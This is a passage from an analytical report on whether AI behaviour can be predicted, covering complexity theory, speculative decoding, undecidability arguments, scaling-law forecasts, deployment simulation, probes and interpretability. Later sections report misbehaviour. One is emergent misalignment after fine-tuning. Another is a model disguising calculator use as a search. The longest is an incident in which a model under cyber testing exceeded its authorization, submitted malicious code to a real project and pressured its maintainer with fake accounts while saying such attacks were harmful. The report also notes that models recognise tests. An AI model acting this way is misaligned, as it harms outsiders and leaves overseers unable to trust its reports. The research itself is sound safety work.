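These theorems describe what a network could do with suitable weights, not what training will find. They also describe how the work grows as inputs get longer, which implies little about inputs of ordinary length. For example, combining a million shuffles in pairs takes 20 rounds, so a network with 100 layers has more than enough depth. The limit on depth matters more for problems where nobody knows how to combine steps, such as running rule 110.

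### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many important tasks are of this second sort. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on these tasks requires more serial steps, however much parallel computing is added. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve in very few rounds. Their examples include cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequences of decisions, and mathematical questions.

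Some of the evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. On four mathematics benchmarks, models did better when they wrote one long chain of reasoning than when they spent the same number of tokens on several short chains and took a vote. When learning to move a simulated humanoid body, a network with eight layers outperformed one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide. So extra depth can improve performance more than extra width. But the experiments do not show that every step of a long computation is necessary.

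Liu and colleagues argue that because the cellular automaton rule 110 is universal, finding a cell in row N requires simulating each step in sequence. Universality alone does not support this conclusion, because the machine padded with idle steps, described in earlier sections, is also universal and has an enormous shortcut.

Liu and colleagues could instead have relied on the fact that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which makes the problem inherently serial if P and NC differ. Neary and Woods (2011) explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that proving P-completeness required a faster simulation than the one in the original universality proof.

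Even P-completeness does not mean that a predictor has to go through every step. Goles and colleagues construct automata that are P-complete to predict but need n² steps to carry out n steps of a Turing machine. In a million steps, such an automaton carries out only about a thousand of the Turing machine's steps, and a predictor could skip most of the rest.

The claim about mathematical questions is even looser. Liu and colleagues point out that the steps of a grade-school problem depend on one another like the gates of a circuit, and evaluating circuits is P-complete. But a problem with a dozen dependent steps could easily fit within 100 layers. They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, that parallel methods may handle most cases in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

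### Shortcuts that networks learn

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and each input symbol means either "flip" or "leave alone".

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can carry out T steps of any finite automaton in about log T layers. The method is the same as for the cups. Each input symbol determines the next state for every possible current state, and two such mappings in a row can be combined into one.

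For a large class of automata, the number of layers need not grow with T. For example, a network can find the final state of the light switch by counting all the flips at once and checking whether the total is odd. The main exceptions are automata that can rearrange their states in ways as complicated as shuffling five cups. The general construction breaks an automaton down into simple counters and memory units, and for an automaton with |Q| states it needs at most 3|Q|² log |Q| + 7|Q| layers. With four states that limit is around a hundred layers, whereas combining instructions in pairs takes only 14 rounds for an input of 10,000 symbols.

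Networks can find such solutions in training. In the experiments reported with these proofs, shallow transformers learned to track many automata almost perfectly on sequences like those they had trained on, but they often failed on sequences that were longer or had an unusual mix of symbols. A network that counts flips, for example, may have learned to tell odd totals from even ones only for the totals it saw in training.

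*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested a more general kind of automaton, which computes with numbers instead of moving between a few states. In theory, six layers should be enough for sequences of 64 symbols. Training produced an accurate network for more than half of the automata, though not always with the expected number of layers. For some automata, even the deepest network tried was not accurate.

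These shortcuts depend on the automaton having few states, because a combined instruction must list where each state leads. A ring of 64 black or white cells is also a finite automaton, but it has 2⁶⁴ states, so the list would have about 18 billion billion entries. A language model's state while it reasons includes everything it has written so far, so it also has too many possible states to list. The theorem therefore gives no practical way to compress a million layer steps of reasoning into a few hundred.

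Image generators can also take more steps than they need. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time, using the same network at every step. Liu and colleagues report that image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and that further training can reduce the number to between one and four with little loss of quality. They also prove that if the network stays within TC⁰, a diffusion model can reliably solve only problems in a slightly broader version of TC⁰, however many steps it takes. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity does not grow with the problem.

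### Drafting tokens with a cheaper model

Many developers already use a shortcut for language models called speculative decoding. A smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. The process then repeats.

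The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone. Suppose the faster model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The large model accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the faster model does.

For example, suppose the small model gives "so" a 60% chance and "but" 40%, while the large model gives each 50%. The large model accepts a drafted "but" every time and a drafted "so" five times in six. It replaces each rejected "so" with "but", which makes each word appear half the time. Overall, it accepts 90% of the drafted words, which is the overlap between the two models' probabilities.

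Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured this overlap on 500 mathematics problems, using a reasoning model with 7 billion weights and a related drafter with 1.5 billion. Each draft was five tokens long. At the usual sampling settings, the average chance of acceptance was about 92% in a subset of 100 problems, and each check produced about five tokens. Acceptance did not fall as the reasoning grew longer, and was slightly higher in the second half.

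The rejections were concentrated at words such as "wait", "however" and "check". The large model accepted only about 79% of these, compared with at least 93% of drafted numbers and mathematical operators. With a drafter from a different family of models, the figure for those words fell to 44%. The reasoning often changes direction at these words, so a drafter can predict most of the text and still miss the changes that determine the answer.

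Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, compared six drafter designs on ten benchmarks. With a target model of 8 billion weights, typical speed-ups ranged from about 2.5 to 3.3 times, with 4.5 to 5 tokens per check. The large model accepted more drafts on tasks where it was more certain of its next token. The most and least predictable benchmarks were both programming tasks, so the subject alone did not determine how predictable a task was.

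Published speed-ups should be read with some caution. On one mathematics benchmark, the speed-up multiples of the fastest and slowest of four designs differed by 4.6 in published results, but by only 1.5 after Zhou and colleagues trained all four on the same data.

A system can run faster while taking more serial steps. Both models in Meng's main comparison have 28 layers. Drafting five tokens one at a time and then checking them takes 6 × 28 = 168 layer steps for about five tokens, or around 34 per token, compared with 28 for the large model alone. The drafter saves time only because its layers are smaller.

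The best design in Zhou and colleagues' comparison drafts a block of tokens in one pass through five layers. The target model has 36 layers, so each round takes 41 layer steps. A round produces 4.7 tokens on average, so each token takes fewer than nine layer steps instead of 36. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) saves more time by drafting while the target model is still checking.

So most tokens can be predicted from the text before them with far less computation than running the large model takes. But the drafters in Zhou and colleagues' study also use the large model's internal state, so they reuse some of its computation.

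The predictions also quickly become unreliable as they get longer. If each token has a 92% chance of acceptance independently of the others, the chance that a 50-token draft is accepted in full is under 2%. *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026) found that lengthening drafts to 16 tokens reduced one drafter's speed-up from 2.24 to 1.83 times. With another drafter, the large model accepted only 6.3% of the tokens, and the system ran at about a third of its normal speed.

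Speculative decoding therefore reduces the work by a modest constant factor. A text twice as long still takes about twice as many checks, and each check depends on the one before. Predicting one feature of the text, such as whether the model will refuse a request, may be much easier than predicting the whole text.

### Does undecidability prevent us from checking AI systems?

Some researchers argue that undecidability, rather than the amount of work, is the main obstacle to checking an AI system. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to alignment, which means acting in accordance with human values and intentions. They reason that any AI with general intelligence must be universal, that the behavior of universal systems is undecidable, and that misalignment is therefore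 inevitable. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable". The group includes Hector Zenil, whose attempts to predict small Turing machines appeared earlier in this report.

Their proof uses the halting problem, but the most general result of this kind is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has it.

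No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain password. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without showing M's output, then prints the password if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could check every program for this property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a general proof along these lines.

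If a program leaks the password, we can confirm this by running it for long enough, but no procedure can confirm the absence of a leak in every program that never leaks it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses this difference in its argument about AI agents.

The premise that AI systems are universal is true only in an idealized sense. One forward pass is far from universal. A transformer with unlimited written reasoning is universal in theory, but a real model can consult only a limited amount of text, and tools and external storage add only a finite amount of memory. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast universal systems with a decidable form of arithmetic that has addition but no multiplication, which they consider too weak for general intelligence. But there are other options, such as a laptop, which has too little memory to be strictly universal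 but can still run any program that fits.

Their proof uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine. The agent's outputs settle if the machine halts and keep changing if it does not. No algorithm can decide for all such agents whether the outputs will settle. The paper extends this to "any LLM AI agent", which does not follow, because a method that fails for some agents may work for the one somebody wants to use. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly points out that Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases. For instance, we can easily prove that a program that only prints "hello" will not reveal a password.

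The conclusion also goes beyond the proof. An agent's outputs might never settle down and still be harmless, because it could keep varying harmless answers forever. A system may also be aligned even if nobody can verify that it is. Undecidability limits what a general checker can establish, so it cannot show that misalignment is inevitable.

Real runs also end. If a model stops after at most 10,000 tokens, we can find out what it does with a given prompt by running it with the same random choices. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if the input has L bits, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Whether any input produces a given behavior is then decidable, but checking them all is infeasible because a prompt of only 125 characters, at eight bits each, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The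 obstacle for such systems is the amount of computation, and a proof that uses a particular system's structure might avoid most of it.

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterward. One property they want is that the system always halts. A language model always stops generating a single response, because developers limit the response's length. An agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

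They write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but this is true only if the inputs are also limited. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some Turing machine for n steps, and prints the password if the machine has halted by then. The program halts for every n, yet no algorithm can decide, for every choice of machine, whether some n makes the program print the password. A fixed limit on the program's total steps solves this problem, because the program can then read only a limited part of any input.

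Melo and colleagues also propose a filter for systems that halt. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it is known to accept. Their simplest example is a network that is supposed to output a probability but might produce 1.3. Forcing every result into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability. This kind of guarantee does not require predicting what the network will compute, so it holds even if the computation is irreducible.

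The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining a judge is the main difficulty in practice. It is easy to check whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but whether code or advice will cause harm may depend on what happens when someone uses it, in which case the judge has to predict that outcome.

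## Forecasting how a trained AI system will behave

Even without a general method for verifying AI systems, developers can try to forecast what a particular system will do. They may want to know what a training run will produce, how often the finished system will behave in a certain way, or what it will do in a particular case. In principle, they could answer all of these questions by doing the training or running the system. But a single response takes seconds, while a large training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so a shortcut is far more useful for predicting the result of training.

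### What a training run will produce

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss on new text falls smoothly as models grow and train on more data, so developers can fit a curve to the losses of several small models and extend it to predict the loss of a much larger one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that this works for loss, but they found that loss is often a poor predictor of particular abilities.

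In a reexamination of 46 tasks from an earlier study, performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18, or 39%. On the others it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate. Small differences in the experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the results followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in a few other details.

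Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. If C is that amount and Q is the share of correct answers, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α,

where A and α depend on the benchmark. Suppose ten times as much computation halves −log Q. Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of Q, so accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, then to 71%, then to 84%, with each tenfold increase. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjust the scores for guessing.

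The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points, although it was 5.6 points for grade-school math problems. They kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed, which removes one source of irregularity, and left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. The formula can therefore be used to extrapolate abilities that small models already show, but not to predict when a missing ability will appear.

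Another option is to train a network to make the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one to predict a model's later accuracy from its losses and scores so far. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard type of curve. It also worked on model families missing from its training data, but it needs the early part of a run to predict the rest.

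### A side effect that nobody predicted

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a behavior that none of these curves would have revealed. They further trained the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of such questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

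Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those researchers generally found the real ones highly surprising. Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), extra training on risky financial advice raised one 70-billion-weight model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

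*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of this may be predictable. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. The activations that a test question produced before the extra training could predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterward. But fitting such a predictor requires scores from models that have already had the training, so the first team to try the training could not have used it.

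I don't think irreducibility explains the surprise. Extra training of this kind takes little compute compared with building a model. Anyone could have discovered the change by asking the new model a few unrelated questions, but researchers had little reason to look for it.

### How often a system will misbehave

A forecaster can estimate how often a model misbehaves without predicting what it will do in any particular conversation. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will contain 100 cases, give or take ten or so. That sample is as informative about a billion conversations as about a million. Each sampled conversation still has to run in full, but the forecaster can skip the others.

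OpenAI uses this approach to estimate how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

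The method was most useful when behavior changed. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older method based on deliberately difficult prompts. But many rates hardly change from one model to the next, and for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall.

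The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, which removed any difference in the users' messages. Most of the error remained, so it must have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

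Sampling also misses very rare events. If a behavior never appears in a million simulated conversations, its true rate could still be as high as three per million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 3,000 cases.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on the ten-thousandth try. The researchers therefore measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a dangerous answer, instead of checking a single attempt. If they fix the wording of that answer in advance, they can compute its probability in a single forward pass.

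Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce the dangerous answer. The statistics of extreme values can be used to estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts produces it once in 100. Ten times as many prompts has halved the number of zeros, from four to two. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will produce the answer once in ten tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in three. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to accuracy, with the amount of computation in place of the number of prompts.

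The researchers fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They tried it on prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Although the forecasts were far from exact, ordinary testing would often have found nothing.

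Small risks can add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

These forecasts assume that the prompts people use after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when the two differ. Attackers' prompts may well differ, because attackers change them when the first ones don't work. The curve also describes the highest probability only on average. The actual highest probability depends on which prompts people happen to try, so even a perfect curve would leave some error.

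### Predicting one answer from a model's activations

For a single prompt, the forecast that takes the least computation may come from the model's activations just after it processes the prompt. Researchers train a probe, usually a simple classifier, to predict from these activations what the model will do. The probe adds almost no computation to the forward pass that processes the prompt, whereas generating a long answer may take thousands of passes.

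*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that such probes could identify in advance many cases in which a model would refuse a request, give in to an attempt to bypass its safeguards or ignore instructions about format. They could also predict the conclusion of some written reasoning before the model wrote it. On 27 sets of text classification problems, using these predictions to stop early made the reasoning 65% faster with little loss of accuracy. The probes therefore provide a shortcut for answering a coarse question about the output, but the behavior of longer outputs was harder to predict.

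*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) first predicts the activations a model will have while answering, then applies probes for behaviors such as deception to the predicted values. The forecasts kept some of the information that real activations would have provided. The experiment used four answers to each prompt, and these can differ. A forecast made from the prompt alone must be the same for all four, so at best it can give an accurate probability.

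A probe's usefulness for forecasting depends on what it has learned to detect. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a language model judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe still gave the valid conclusion a higher score in 96% of pairs, so the model's activations contained information that was not reflected in its answers. That probe is useful for finding out which conclusions are valid, but a forecaster predicting the model's answers should ignore it and always predict "yes".

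### Asking a model what it would do

Asking the model itself would be simpler. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways in different situations, then compared the predictions with the rates measured in nine sets of behavioral tests. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were no help.

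| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions improved when they saw the questions, but not when they were asked about "you". The predictions seem to draw on a rough theory of how AI systems behave and on little information specific to the model itself. Given only a description, the models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent.

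Other models' behavior was not always a good guide either. The correlation was 0.89 for gaming the measure of success on a task, where models behave alike, but slightly negative on one test of whether agents follow a given policy. In cases like the second, researchers have to measure the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behavior. The training improved some predictions but also changed the models' behavior, so each model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

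### When the answer and the action disagreed

An incident in July 2026 shows how misleading a model's answers can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model could also reach the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

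The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. They condensed the record of its work into a summary, as agents routinely do during long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either questioned the model or let it continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet.

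After about four additions, the model's answers usually described an attack as harmful and out of bounds. But the model kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models the researchers compared also often attacked in situations where their answers predicted harm to real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three of the seven models.

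Asking took much less computation than running the model for up to 50 turns, but it gave the wrong forecast. In the runs without an explicit order to stop, one could have predicted the behavior by assuming that a model about to attack would go ahead, so the wrong forecast is not evidence that the behavior was irreducible. Because every replay began when the model was about to attack, the experiment doesn't show how often it would plan an attack in the first place. To measure that, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

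### Tests that a model recognizes

The low rates for newer Claude models are hard to interpret. The possibility of an alignment test came up in their written reasoning much more often than in Mythos 5's, where it came up in only 2% of runs, so they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead overstate how often it would attack targets it believed were real, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

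Traditional tests are easy for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. Replies to real users' messages looked much more natural than traditional tests, which is another advantage of OpenAI's method. The same realism is harder to achieve for agents that change files or contact other systems, because letting an untested model use the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

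If a model can distinguish a test from real use, the inputs differ, and the model may respond to them differently. An evaluator can then run the model exactly on the test and still wrongly forecast its behavior in real use.

### Does predictability cost power?

In essays on AI since 2023, Wolfram has argued that there is a trade-off between a system's predictability and its power. If we constrain a system enough to know what it will do, he reasons, we prevent it from making full use of its ability to compute.

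The argument is convincing if "predictable" means that a fast method gives the system's complete output, because we could then use that method and skip most of the system's own computation. But people usually want assurance about only a few features of the output, and a check like the filter that Melo and colleagues propose can provide it with little extra computation. For example, a program that searches for two factors of a large number can multiply each pair it finds and print the pair only if the product is right. This check guarantees that any printed pair is correct, takes one multiplication per pair, and does not limit the search. Unpredictability also does not imply power, since a machine that prints coin tosses is unpredictable but computes nothing useful.

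### Predicting the win without the moves

Knowing a system's goals may provide a different kind of shortcut. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in 2008 that he could not predict the world champion Garry Kasparov's chess moves but could predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player. A player who could always predict Kasparov's next move could play it themselves and would be just as strong. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues that we may know what a smarter-than-human AI is trying to achieve, and even expect it to succeed, without being able to foresee its actions.

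Someone can predict a chess program by running a copy of it. For people who have to work out the moves by their own reasoning, the result of the game can be far easier to predict than the moves that lead to it.

Knowing that a chess player wants to win helps predict the result only if one player is much stronger. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 91%. Equal ratings give 50%, and knowing that both players want to win doesn't help predict the winner. Ratings are calculated from past games, so the forecast depends on a record of behavior as well as on a goal.

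An AI system's goal is often uncertain. Developers choose what to reward in training, but emergent misalignment shows that training can have effects they did not intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased toward completing its task, though they consider this hard to establish. One of their results fits this idea. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. A forecaster who assumed that Mythos 5 would do whatever completed the task would expect more attacks where they were easier. The same assumption would have been wrong for Opus 5, which had the same assignment.

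Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what we care about most. It hardly matters how the chess champion wins, because every legal move is harmless, but in AISI's test the harm came from how the model pursued its goal. Someone could have correctly predicted that a capable model would work hard to get the data without foreseeing that it would attack a stranger's software project. Goals are a useful shortcut when knowing them is enough to answer the question being asked. The more ways a system has to reach its goal, the harder it is to predict from the goal which one it will choose.

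### Which obstacles come from irreducibility

We can separate irreducibility from other obstacles by imagining a forecaster who has an exact copy of the system, all its future inputs and the random numbers it will use. This forecaster could get the right answer by running the copy. If a real forecaster fails only because they lack one of these things, irreducibility is not the cause. Irreducibility becomes an obstacle when running the copy would take too long or cost too much and no other method needs less computation.

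| What is hard to forecast | Main obstacle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that no small model shows | Missing data, and perhaps irreducibility | Larger trial runs, or a theory of how abilities arise |
| The rate of calculator hacking | Simulated conditions unlike real ones | A more faithful environment |
| A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations | Too few samples | Sampling that favors risky prompts |
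| Which of several answers a prompt will produce | Randomness | Fixing the random numbers, or forecasting a probability |
| Real behavior, from a test the model recognizes | Different inputs | More realistic tests |
| The work of an agent over several days | Unknown replies from people and tools, and perhaps irreducibility | Records of similar tasks, or a question about fewer details |

For a single response, irreducibility makes little practical difference, because a developer can just run the model. It could matter much more for training. If only a full training run could reveal whether a model would acquire a dangerous ability, developers would find out only after they had built the model. The smooth curves for average loss show that developers can predict some results of training without a full run, but nobody has shown whether they can do so for every important ability.

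## Compressing a trained network into a simple theory

Each forecast in the previous section covered one kind of behavior. A theory of the whole network would be more useful if it were simple enough to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. But even if a network has a short description, predicting its behavior may still take a lot of computation.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain neural networks mathematically, points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of its weights, the length of the shortest program that prints them, is therefore small. But finding AlphaZero's next move from this short description would require repeating the whole training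 first. The weights are a far longer description but much faster to use. There may be a series of programs between these two, each longer and quicker to run than the last.

A language model's training recipe may not be short, because it includes the training text, which can take up more space than the weights.

A useful theory has to be short, quick to apply and accurate, and these aims conflict. Adding exceptions to a theory makes it more accurate but longer. A table of answers is quick to use, but it is enormous and covers only the inputs it lists.

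### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained networks generally have no simple theory. He studies very simple substitutes for neural networks that he calls rule arrays. A rule array works like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step can follow either of two rules, such as rule 4 or rule 146. These choices correspond to a network's weights. To train an array, Wolfram changes one choice at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats.

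In one experiment, Wolfram trained arrays to produce a pattern that grows from a single black cell, survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. Training succeeded, but most of the arrays had no visible plan. Wolfram says they just "happen to work". He got similar results when he trained arrays to compute a simple numerical function, which took 50,000 random changes. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall stands, but only the shapes of the stones explain its pattern. In his view, training similarly assembles pieces of irreducible computation, so we should not expect a readable account of how a network works.

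The experiments don't show that the arrays are irreducible. Wolfram judges them mostly by how complicated they look. Each array is a fixed grid that runs for a fixed number of steps, so definitions based on how running time grows don't apply. A disorderly list of rule choices is hard to describe briefly, but that doesn't make the array slow to run.

The disorder also depends on the method of training, since a task with a messy solution can also have a tidy one that a different search would find. For the 50-step task, Wolfram notes that one well-placed cell with the second rule would be enough, but random changes normally miss this solution. On a similar task, he tried every possible change at each stage and made the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this produced a solution he describes as "mechanical", but the same method got stuck on the numerical function.

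Wolfram also allows for what he calls a loophole, which is that every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility. Large networks do show regularities, such as smooth training curves, but he doubts that these will tell us much about how a network processes information.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reach a similar conclusion without relying on irreducibility. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they criticize attempts to explain a network's behavior by identifying the neurons and connections responsible for it. They doubt that a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, since its weights fill terabytes. If one could, the model could probably be made far smaller. A compressed account would also tend to leave out unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the dangers are often in those cases.

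Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do, instead of individual parts.

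The comparison of sizes is a persuasive argument against a short theory of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against a short theory of one behavior, because a single large-scale feature, like the pressure in a gas tank, can have a short theory. The large-scale approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer also depends on this.

ARC responds by dropping the requirement that people can read the explanation. According to its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to work out how the network behaves. This approach gives up shortness to keep speed and accuracy.

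In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. In mathematics and physics, people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result they got from a computation. The second is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it was, so a search like the one that trained a network could also explain its behavior. The director considers the first bet very likely to succeed and gives the second less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance overall of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

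The historical record may be biased toward success, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they have some hope of solving. But even if the first bet is right, it does not conflict with irreducibility. Someone who correctly expects roughly equal numbers of black and white cells in rule 30's center column may still have to run the rule to find the color of the billionth cell.

### A network that adds by rotating

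The best-known network with a short theory is one that learned modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7.

The network treats each number as a rotation. If 1 stands for 1/113 of a full turn, then 100 and 20 together make 120/113 of a turn, which leaves the same angle as 7/113. To choose an answer, the network compares this angle with the angle for every possible answer c. For inputs a and b, the score of c is

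cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k sets how far each number rotates. The score is 1 when c is correct. But with k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. A wrong answer that does well with one value usually does badly with another.

This theory is quick and accurate, and it replaces more than 200,000 weights with a line of trigonometry. However, modular addition was an unusually favorable case, because the researchers already knew a simple rule for the right answers. Even then, they could not tell from the rule how the network worked. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that other networks learn the same task with a different algorithm.

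### How understanding shortens a proof

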